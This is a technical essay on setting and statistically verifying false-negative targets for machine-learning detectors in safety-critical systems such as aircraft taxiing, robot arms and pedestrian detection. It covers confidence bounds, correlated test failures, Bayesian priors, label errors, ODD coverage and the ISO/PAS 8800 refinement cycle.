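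The number of samples required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin ε, so using the whole gap of 0.024 would reduce this figure to about 6,600. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of bounded values. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 samples at the original margin for a true rate near 0.1.

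The requirement is harder to meet than it looks because the samples must be independent. Twelve images of the same sign, taken within about a second, are far from 12 independent samples. If the developers counted only one image from each encounter, they would need about 13,200 flights with two signs each to collect 26,393 samples. They could collect them faster by driving past signs on purpose, but then they would have to show that the resulting mix of signs, weather and light is representative.

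### Treating images as independent

Pai concedes that the binomial formula doesn't strictly apply. Successive images from a moving camera are correlated, and a network that always gives the same output for the same input will produce correlated errors.

In defence, Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety objective because they follow mathematically from it, and that the binomial formula serves only to specify them. To verify the requirements, developers must use realistic, correlated image sequences, and they can't use the formula as evidence that the finished component is safe.

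The restriction on verification is sound, but the argument from construction seems circular, since the objective follows from a miss probability of 0.1 only if the misses are independent. A network that always misses one sign in ten and never misses the others also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it fails 500 times as often as the limit allows. Persistent errors can therefore be much worse than random ones at the same average rate, although Pai describes random errors as the tolerable worst case because they lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong.

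The derivation is still useful if developers treat 0.1 per image as a design goal and 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign as the main requirement. Pai lists both and says that the component must be verified against both. A team that tested only the rate per image could follow the arithmetic correctly and still have an unsafe system.

### Converting between images, demands and hours

The aircraft example uses three units: misses per image, failures per sign and failures per flight hour. Getting from images to signs requires the length of the window, the counting rule and an assumption about how misses cluster. The step from signs to hours is simpler. Each sign is a demand, and

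dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

At Pai's limit, multiplying half a sign per hour by 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour, which is a tenth of the objective for the alert.

Whether a failure rate per demand is acceptable depends on how often demands occur. Suppose a person detector for a robot arm fails on one approach in 100,000. In a closed-off cell where someone approaches the arm once every 50 hours, that is 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in five million hours, which is within the range for PL d. At an assembly station with 20 approaches an hour, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 hours, which is too high even for PL a. To match the closed-off cell, the detector at the assembly station would have to fail on no more than one approach in 100 million.

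The demand rate is therefore part of the target, and developers have to measure it or justify an assumption about it. It can also change while the detector stays the same, for instance if the factory moves a walkway closer to the arm. Kurzidem and colleagues leave out the demand rate when they compare misses per image directly with the hourly limit for PL b.

This conversion is cautious because it counts every failed demand as dangerous, although a worker whom the detector misses may still walk past the arm unharmed. For their motion-prediction system, Thumm and colleagues treat wrong predictions and dangerous contacts as separate events. They count control cycles of 4 milliseconds instead of approaches, so an hour contains 900,000 of them. Their upper bound on wrong predictions is 1.3% per cycle, which would mean up to 11,700 an hour. Hardly any of these would cause harm, because the robot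 must also touch the person. To estimate how often that happens, they replayed the wrong predictions with the person at random positions around a simulated robot. Four of 265 billion placements led to a dangerous contact. Multiplying the number of cycles per hour by the upper bounds on both probabilities gives their bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That figure depends heavily on how much time people spend in the robot's path, which is 2.3 minutes of every hour in the simulation. If a real worker spent 23 minutes of every hour there, and dangerous contacts rose in proportion, the bound would be close to 10⁻⁵, far outside the range for PL d.

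### A target from braking distance and frame rate

Developers don't always start from an accident rate. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, started from a rule for the vehicle: a self-driving car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived three performance requirements for the object detector:

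- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify the pedestrians on or close to it.
- In a sequence of images, it shall not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame out of five.
- It shall place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the distance on braking. They assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and say that it needs around 50 metres to stop comfortably. Steady braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, because the car would cover 50 metres in the three seconds only if it didn't slow down. The requirement therefore includes a margin of about 25 metres that they don't mention. The car covers that distance in about a second and a half at 60 km/h, and a slow computer could use up much of that time.

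The limit of one frame in five comes from the software's design. The camera delivers 30 images a second, the computer may not be able to identify every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The limit of 50 centimetres is based on a judgement that this is a sufficient safety margin.

They add two robustness requirements. The detector must perform as required in every situation within the ODD, which covers British roads in daylight and variable weather, and it must still do so when other parts of the system fail in defined ways, such as a scratched camera lens. The data must therefore include pedestrians of different ages and poses, partly hidden pedestrians, and images that show the effects of the defined failures.

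A reviewer can trace where each requirement comes from, but the requirements don't include a limit on how often the car may fail to stop. The rule allowing one missed frame in five has no permitted probability of violation, so a single bad sequence breaks it. In that respect it is much stricter than Pai's requirement. A detector with independent misses and a miss probability of 0.1 would be good enough for the aircraft, but it would miss two or more frames in about 8% of five-frame sequences. The rule does have the advantage of directly ruling out long runs of misses, which an average rate can't do.

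Gauerhof and colleagues did not test the rule, because they lacked the software to follow a pedestrian through successive frames. They tested a network on a public set of driving videos. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Most of the pedestrians in the videos were much closer than 50 metres, so the data couldn't have shown whether the detector met the distance requirement. The study demonstrates well how explicit requirements expose gaps in a data set, but it provides little evidence about whether these particular numbers are strict enough.

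### Whether anyone can derive the target in advance

Kurzidem and colleagues doubt that a derivation like Pai's is possible at the start of a project, when they say a complete specification is infeasible and nobody can derive definite performance requirements for an ML model. Standards offer limited help. Patel and Jung note that ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the insufficiencies of a road vehicle's intended functions, defines an acceptance criterion for risk but uses "performance targets" for components without defining the term. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives requirements for ML components from system requirements. They add that a high recall, meaning that a detector finds a large share of the real objects, doesn't translate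 directly into safe operation.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects more broadly that ML models can fail in new ways, and that nobody can quantify these failures the way engineers quantify failures in control systems, which makes it hard to determine even the tolerable risk for a given hazard. This objection is persuasive for a general-purpose system with an open-ended list of possible harms, but weaker for a robot arm or a runway sign, where the harm is known in advance and its severity doesn't depend on how the detector works. Unknown failures make it harder to show that a detector meets the target, but they don't necessarily change what the target should be.

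A more serious problem is that the calculation needs inputs that nobody has at the outset, above all how misses cluster. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show how much the target can depend on this clustering. Their system keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, and the probability of the car leaving the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability that the lane detector fails in 143 consecutive frames. To allow for correlated errors, they assume that the probability of failure rises by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and conclude that the detector may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames. If errors were independent, the same limit would allow it to be wrong in 86% of frames.

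The factor of 1.05 is an assumption, and the calculation looks doubtful. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the one before, reproduces Shahbeigi and colleagues' 2.7%, but the "probabilities" exceed 1 about halfway through the sequence. They then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits four times as many errors. They explain this by citing other protections in the system and offline validation results, but give no calculation connecting the two figures. Although their chain of requirements runs from the hazard to the model, the final number is still largely a matter of judgement.

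The usual reply is that a target can be provisional. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend starting with an incomplete specification and improving it during development. If the component can't meet a requirement and no remedy exists, the developers renegotiate the requirement with the stakeholders. This is reasonable up to a point, since testing reveals things developers couldn't have known beforehand. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a similar process, in which engineers and stakeholders interpret each failure and decide whether to revise the assumptions, the ODD or the goal itself. But it leaves open under what conditions such revisions converge on a stable set of requirements, and calls this an important question for safety-critical systems in changing environments.

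Deriving the target from the hazard gives some protection against the temptation to revise the target until the detector meets it. Even if several of the inputs are guesses, anyone who wants to change the target has to change one of them.

Suppose the sign detector has a miss probability of 0.14 per image. Pai's formula then gives a failure rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, more than twice the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The developers could change the counting rule to five detections out of 12, which would reduce the failure rate to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, and then check whether the extra false alarms are acceptable. They could also lower the maximum taxiing speed to get more images of each sign. Either change would justify a new limit per image without changing the limit per sign. Raising the limit per sign because the network can't meet it would instead mean accepting more missed signs, and the people responsible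 for the aircraft's safety would have to agree to that risk explicitly.

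## What a measured false-negative rate does and does not show

Once the developers have a target, they test the detector against it. Suppose the robot arm's detector may miss at most 2% of the people who approach the arm, and it misses two in a trial of 200 approaches. The point estimate, which is the miss rate measured in the test, is 1%. This is within the limit, but a detector with a true miss rate of 3% would also miss two or fewer people in about one such trial out of 17.

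Developers can allow for luck by using an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. A 95% bound is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. Two misses in 200 approaches give a bound of 3.1%, so the test does not support the 2% claim. With 20 misses in 2,000 approaches, the point estimate is still 1%, but the bound falls to about 1.5%, so the test supports the claim.

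*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares two meanings of "95% confidence". In the classical sense, a component that is worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This does not mean that a component that passed has a 95% probability of being good. If a company submitted only bad detectors, every pass would be a mistake. In the Bayesian sense, the assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate seems (the prior distribution) and then updates this prior with the test results. The 95% is the resulting probability that the failure rate is below the bound, and it depends on the prior.

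### The zero-failure rule

The arithmetic is simplest when a test produces no misses at all. If each trial has a probability p of a miss and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below p at 95% confidence, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. When the failure rate is measured per hour, the same rule gives the number of hours.

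| Claim at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻² per demand | 299 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per demand | about 300,000 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (upper limit of PL b) | about 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour (upper limit of PL d) | about 3 million hours, or 342 years |

The first of these is readily achievable. The German train project safe.trAIn considers 1% per demand appropriate and could support that figure with 299 independent encounters. Supporting Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per runway sign would take about 15,000 signs, fewer than the 26,393 samples Pai asks for to verify the rate per image.

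Allowing for misses makes the test longer. To claim a false-negative rate below 1%, a plan that allows one miss needs 473 trials, and one that allows two needs 628. The developers have to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after every miss gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

### Very low failure rates

The classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates comes from the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were handing flight controls over to software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running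 in parallel, and one failure would be too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Repairing each fault as it is found can also take too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

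In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the other kinds of evidence that developers offer, such as redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all of it combined would often fall several orders of magnitude short of the most demanding requirements.

Butler and Finelli acknowledged that a system needs far less testing if it rarely receives an input and developers can test it much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same target would take 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but a person detector may. In the closed-off robot cell, where someone approaches once every 50 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows one failure in 2,000 approaches. Testers could support that rate with 6,000 staged approaches, which would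 take 200 hours at two minutes each, instead of 34 years in normal operation. At the assembly station, with 20 approaches an hour, the same limit would require six million staged approaches, or almost 23 years of continuous testing.

Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini, looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), wrote that developers could now simulate very extensive testing. If a simulator runs ten million approaches, the main doubt is then whether the simulated people and test equipment are realistic, and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if an output was correct, can be trusted. For example, the hourly bound that Thumm and colleagues obtained for their motion-prediction system depends on simulated placements of a person.

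Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had not set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand beyond which no claim would be credible, though other researchers often credited them with one. They thought it would be absurd to apply such a limit to all systems. What developers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the confidence they need. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini added that writing out the probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish while leaving a more modest version provable.

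According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The original argument still holds for a target of 10⁻⁹, but no one would reasonably require a camera-based detector to meet that target on its own. For targets between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ per demand, running enough tests is often feasible. Ensuring that the tests meet the formula's assumptions is harder.

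### When one miss makes the next more likely

The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials. To study what happens without this assumption, Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters. One is the failure rate x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n tests without a failure is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, a failure does not affect the next test and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A larger λ produces runs of failures separated by longer runs of successes.

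Suppose a detector misses 1% of the people in its images, but λ is 0.9, so its misses come in runs of ten on average. A worker who crouches for one second in front of a camera that takes ten images a second could easily cause such a run. If misses were independent, the detector would have a 5% chance of getting through 299 images without a miss, but the formula gives a 73% chance. The testers would need almost 3,000 images to bring that down to 5%, so ten images provide about as much evidence as one independent trial. Counting approaches instead of images avoids this problem, though approaches by the same worker on the same afternoon may still be alike.

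In the extreme case where λ is 1, the system fails either every test or none, so a whole test campaign counts as a single trial. A system with a failure rate just above 10⁻⁴ would then pass the campaign with a probability of almost 0.9999, however many tests it contains.

Assessors seldom know λ, so Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's doubts. In one example, three assessors have different prior beliefs about the failure rate. Each sees a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, their confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ first rises, much as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

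Good results can reduce confidence, because the longer a perfect record gets, the more plausible it becomes that something is wrong with the test. The test cases may be too easy, or the oracle may be failing to register errors. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since it assigns the assessors' 5% doubt to the extreme case where λ is 1. Most testers could find evidence against that case. For example, they could bring in new workers on different days, or deliberately block the camera's view of a person to check that the test equipment records a miss.

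Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found two ways to prevent the decline. One is to have evidence that the software may be entirely free of faults, which they consider plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving software that relies on machine learning. The other, surprisingly, is to observe some failures. Isolated failures among many successes suggest that failures don't persist and that the test can detect them. However, with each failure, the assessor needs considerably more testing to support the same claim.

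The model links each test only to the one before and assumes the failure rate stays constant, so it cannot represent a detector that does worse every winter afternoon when the light fades.

### Worst-case results without a full prior

Even when tests are independent, a Bayesian assessor has to choose a prior, and the choice can matter as much as the data. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution. They may have reason to give some probability to a failure rate below 10⁻⁴, but no reason to spread that probability in a particular way within that range. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst result that any prior consistent with such partial beliefs can give.

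Salako and Muhammad started their main comparison from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An assessor with this prior who wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. Depending on where they drew the boundary between the upper two ranges, the worst-case requirement was between 39,294 and 46,861 demands. For two other claims that also need 4,602 demands under the uniform prior, the worst-case requirement reached almost 52,000.

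A single failure roughly doubles the number of demands required under the uniform prior, to 9,229 for the first claim. In the worst case, the number rises to between about 52,000 and 63,000. If the assessor's middle range extends above about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for this claim, no number of later successes can justify the claim after one failure. This is because the failure rules out perfect software, and the worst-case prior then contains no failure rate low enough to support the claim.

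The tenfold difference is specific to these examples. A uniform prior gives only a 0.01% chance to failure rates below 10⁻⁴, so all the assessors in the comparison start out sceptical, and one with good prior evidence could need far fewer tests. But the results show how much an apparently statistical conclusion can depend on the shape of a prior that nobody had grounds to choose. This matters especially for learned components, because failure-free tests are rare for them and a single failure can have such serious consequences.

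### Test data that match the place of use

A confidence bound applies only to the population the testers sampled. If they photograph workers only in summer, more photographs will give a more precise estimate of the miss rate in summer clothing, but that estimate may be wrong for winter.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured how much one missing condition could raise the miss rate of their stop-sign recogniser. It missed 3.33% of the signs in a well-known set of German traffic-sign images. The set had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. If a tenth of the signs in operation were snowy and the artificial snow were realistic, the overall miss rate would be 6.3%, almost twice the original 3.33%. The 32.6% is better evidence that snow weakens the recogniser than of how much,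 because real snow might have a smaller or larger effect.

Counting the conditions in the data doesn't necessarily reveal such a gap. For a second system, which marks railway tracks in camera images, Sahu and Carlan checked how many pairs of labels from their description of the ODD occurred together in the test data. The data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this figure didn't account for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the average overlap between the marked and the true track areas fell from 58% to 44%.

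Staged tests raise the same difficulty for the robot arm. The 6,000 approaches that would be enough for the closed-off cell are informative only if the people in them behave like maintenance workers. Volunteers who walk upright towards the arm every two minutes would supply the required number of approaches but leave out the kneeling, reaching and carrying that real maintenance involves. A random sample of real approaches is the most reliable source, but at one approach every 50 hours, collecting 6,000 would take the same 34 years.

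### Label errors and use outside the ODD

A test compares the detector's output with human labels, some of which are wrong. If both the annotator and the detector overlook a worker behind a stack of boxes, the test records no miss. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that images that are hard to label are often also hard for the model, so developers can't assume that label errors and misses are unrelated.

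They propose to include label errors in the calculation, together with two other things that a test result leaves out: use outside the ODD, and checks during operation that catch some of the errors. Their formula for the highest probability of an undetected miss can be written as

P(undetected miss) ≤ (t + l) × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

- t is the upper confidence bound from the test.
- l is the share of wrong labels, all of which count as hidden misses.
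- o is the share of inputs from outside the ODD, all of which count as misses because nobody can test them representatively.
- d is the share of misses that a check catches during operation.
- g is the share of inputs from outside the ODD that the system recognises as such.

The example, which uses invented figures, is a stop-sign recogniser for German roads with a target false-negative rate of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images with stop signs, a point estimate would allow 200 misses, but meeting the target at that confidence level requires fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the recogniser must miss fewer than 64.

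The table shows how high the test's upper bound can be for the recogniser to meet the target. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Highest test bound with perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05% of inputs from outside the ODD | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A check that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
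| A position check that notices most trips abroad | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Label errors halve the permitted bound in the first row and cut it by two thirds in the second. Checks during operation can compensate for these errors, but the safety case also needs evidence that the checks work. The 30% comes from a hypothetical test in which a check caught 85 of about 200 misses. That is 42%, and the 30% is lower to allow for chance. A better recogniser would produce fewer misses for testing the check.

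The formula can also be used to quickly identify claims that the evidence cannot support. Without a check on labels or scope, the bound cannot be lower than either l or o. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, no amount of testing on those images can support a target of 10⁻⁵ under these assumptions. For the robot arm, such a target would also require evidence that fewer than one approach in 100,000 falls outside the ODD, for example because a visitor carries an umbrella or a lamp has failed. Developers may be able to relax the assumption about labels by having several people re-examine the images, which is cheaper than collecting new ones.

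The value of o is the weakest part of the calculation. Kläs and colleagues say that developers usually can't derive it from statistics alone and have to rely partly on expert estimates, which should be pessimistic. They reject numerical credit for advanced software that detects unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the ODD. A position check can be given numerical credit, because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably satellite positioning detects it. The safety case still relies on judgement, but the formula lets reviewers see each judgement and challenge it.

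### An average that hides a group

A representative test with perfect labels can still mislead if the detector misses some people much more often than others. Suppose a test for the robot arm covers 10,000 independent approaches and the limit is again 2%.

| Group | Approaches | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9,500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Crouching | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |

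The upper bound for the whole test is about 1.7%, so the detector passes. Yet it misses one crouching worker in five, which is ten times the limit. Those workers may be at the greatest risk, for example because they are clearing a jam beside the arm and can't step back quickly. The overall rate also depends on how many workers crouch. If the factory introduces a task for which 30% of them do, the rate rises to 6.4%, even though the detector is no worse for either group.

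Testing each group separately takes a lot of data, because under the zero-failure rule every group needs 299 approaches without a miss to support a limit of 1%. The stop-sign example for AMLAS had 1,728 combinations of conditions, and testing each of them to that standard would take more than 500,000 approaches. Developers therefore have to decide which groups matter, preferably from the hazard analysis and before they see the results.

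*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* takes the division much further. Its method splits the possible inputs into many small cells, each containing inputs that are so similar that they should all have the same correct label. A cell might contain one image of a crouching worker along with slightly darker, noisier or shifted versions of it. The assessor estimates the share of inputs in each cell that the model gets wrong and weights it by how often such inputs occur in use, which engineers call the operational profile. The sum over all cells is the probability of misclassification per random input:

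P(misclassification) = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

This method uses information that an ordinary test discards. If the model recognises the worker in the original image but not in 30% of the altered versions, an ordinary test records a success, but this method records an error rate of 0.3 for the cell. It also differs from the usual robustness tests, which look for any small change that makes the model fail, or average over images without weighting them by how common they are. A weakness that affects one input in a million should count for less than one that affects one in ten.

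The paper applies the method to simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. The method is appealing because it links a technical property of the model to a rate that a safety case can use. But setting the weights requires the same knowledge of the place of use as designing a representative test, and an image has so many pixels that nobody can examine every cell. If developers build the cells around images they already have, the cells will still omit any posture that nobody photographed.

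### Estimating performance by situation

A coarser division of the operational design domain (ODD) is easier to apply. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain, night", and keep a separate estimate for each. They intend the method mainly for field data, for instance from a detector that runs alongside an existing system without controlling anything.

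For each situation, the method counts successes and failures and expresses the result in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus with a separate value for uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the standard settings give an expected success rate of (r + 1) / (r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). With no data, the expected success rate is therefore 50% and the uncertainty is 1. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather.

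*Uncertainty-aware evaluation of quantitative ML safety requirements*, a 2024 paper by Burton, Herd and Zacchi, belongs to the same line of work as this approach. Herd and colleagues cite the paper as an example of using subjective logic to model how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

They first checked the method on 5,000 simulated cycles with eight situations and known failure rates, and it recovered those rates. They then trained YOLOv12, a current object detector, on a large public set of driving images and analysed its results on the 10,000 validation images. The table gives their results for people, converted from success rates to miss rates.

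| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated miss rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 34.7% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 35.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 41.9% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 75.0% | 0.0833 |

The result for fog barely affects the overall figure because only 22 of almost 25,000 people appear in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurred, the miss rate stayed the same but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as for the pooled data. For bicycles, cars and trucks, it was between 15 and 25 times as large. The uncertainty is larger because the combined estimate takes into account that some situations have little data and that nobody knows exactly how common each one is.

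The uncertainty in this method depends only on the number of observations, so a thousand people photographed in one street count for as much as a thousand from all over the country. The method also treats all misses within a situation as equally serious and equally likely, although missing a person close to the car is worse than missing one in the distance, and people in dark clothing at night may be missed more often. Dividing the situations further would help, but each new condition multiplies their number, and many would contain almost no data.

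Wrong information about the situation can make the detector look better than it is. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, and the estimate for fog improved noticeably even when the share of wrong assignments was small. The estimate for snowy nights, for which they had more data, was less sensitive to wrong assignments. Older results count as much as new ones, so the estimate may lag behind if the detector gets worse. As with the missing fog label in the railway data, the method can't give an estimate for a situation that nobody has defined.

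Herd and colleagues suggest that developers improve the model if the success rate is too low and the uncertainty is small. If the success rate looks adequate but the uncertainty is large, they suggest collecting more data or excluding the situation from the ODD. They place fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which is hard to reconcile with the model missing 17 of 22 people. If those observations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 55% to 92%, well above the overall rate. However, several of the 22 may have been in the same picture, and fog had the most striking result of many situations, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. More foggy images would show how large the weakness is, but the existing ones are already a good reason to look for its cause.

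## From a missed target to an added safety measure: the refinement cycle

When a test shows that a detector misses too many people, the developers have to find out why, change something and test again. The car industry has a published procedure for this, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers only road vehicles in series production, but researchers have begun to apply it to factory robots, which have no equivalent yet.

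### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

In the version that Kurzidem and colleagues use, each round of the cycle has five steps:

1. *Requirements.* The developers analyse the hazards, define the ODD and derive safety requirements for the ML component.
2. *Data.* They decide which situations the data must cover, then collect and label the images.
3. *Architecture.* They choose the sensors, the model and any conventional software around it.
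4. *Evaluation.* They measure the component's performance and compare it with the requirements.
5. *Safety measures.* They identify functional insufficiencies, judge how dangerous each one is and choose a remedy.

To fix the problem, developers return to an earlier step, for example to collect more images or add a sensor. They repeat the cycle until they have enough evidence for the safety case. The work continues after deployment, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that insufficiencies found in operation should also lead to new requirements.

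This approach suits problems that nobody can fully specify, because the developers learn what their specification left out by looking at the detector's mistakes. They may not think of "a worker carrying a large box, seen from above" as a separate case until the detector misses one. Likewise, if the detector turns out to be sensitive to something they had considered irrelevant, they add it to the ODD and collect data on it.

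Developers still have to decide when to stop refining. ISO gives no detailed criteria for acceptable remaining risk, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly, and it leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division of labour. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but according to the paper, this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves with a human on standby. A team that has no such rate can repeat the cycle many times without knowing whether it has finished.

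The cause of a weakness should determine the remedy. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers assess the risk of each failed test and then trace the error to the requirements, the data, the model's design or the development process. A component may also miss its requirements because suitable data are hard to find, the model doesn't cope with new conditions, or the evidence is too weak to show that it complies. In the last case the component may already be good enough, and more testing could be the right response.

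### One round with a robot arm

Kurzidem and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich describe a first round of the cycle for a person detector. In their scenario, trained workers walk freely around a production hall, sometimes carrying things, while driverless carts deliver goods to a fixed robot arm. The arm has to stop for people but not for carts, since a collision with a cart wouldn't hurt anyone. According to *PROTECT*, Fraunhofer IKS's description of the project behind the study, the prototype has three zones. The arm runs at full speed when someone is in the first, slows down if someone enters the second and stops if someone enters the third.

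The researchers recreated this scene in a laboratory. Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth images from different angles, so one camera may see a person hidden from another.

The main safety requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. For the ML component, this means that the false-negative rate within the ODD must be "sufficiently low", which Kurzidem and colleagues define as PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The PL b limit is ten times the limit for PL d, the usual level for such robots.

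The test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people. The detector missed 1,897 of these people, a false-negative rate of about 0.25. The researchers had deliberately looked for scenes that are difficult for detectors, including ones where people were partly hidden or completely covered. The rate is therefore probably higher than it would be on an ordinary shift, but still far too high for the arm to rely on single images.

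Their proposed solution is aggregation over frames. If the arm stops as soon as any image in a series shows a person, the system fails only when the detector misses the person in every image. With independent misses, the probability of n misses in a row is 0.2518ⁿ:

- eight images: 0.2518⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵
- nine images: 0.2518⁹ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁶

A series of nine images is thus the first to get below 10⁻⁵. Kurzidem and colleagues say the calculation is valid only if the samples are statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. They then show two insufficiencies of their own detector, one involving a person tying a shoe and the other a person hidden behind a box. By this definition the samples aren't independent, so the calculation can't show that the detector meets the target.

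### Units and walking speed

The nine-image figure would have other problems even if the misses were independent. Kurzidem and colleagues did not make the following calculations, which use the study's miss rate and walking speed. The ten entries an hour and ten images a second are assumptions.

The figure of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per series of nine images, but the target is a rate per hour. If ten people an hour enter the danger zone and each gets one series, the rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is four times the limit and meets only PL a. A series of nine images would meet the target if no more than two people entered an hour, but ten entries an hour would require a series of 11.

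Workers who stay near the arm are a further problem. If the arm restarts after nine images with no person detected, an hour at ten images a second contains 4,000 separate chances of a wrong restart. The expected number of wrong restarts is 0.016 for each hour that someone spends in the zone, or one in about 60 hours.

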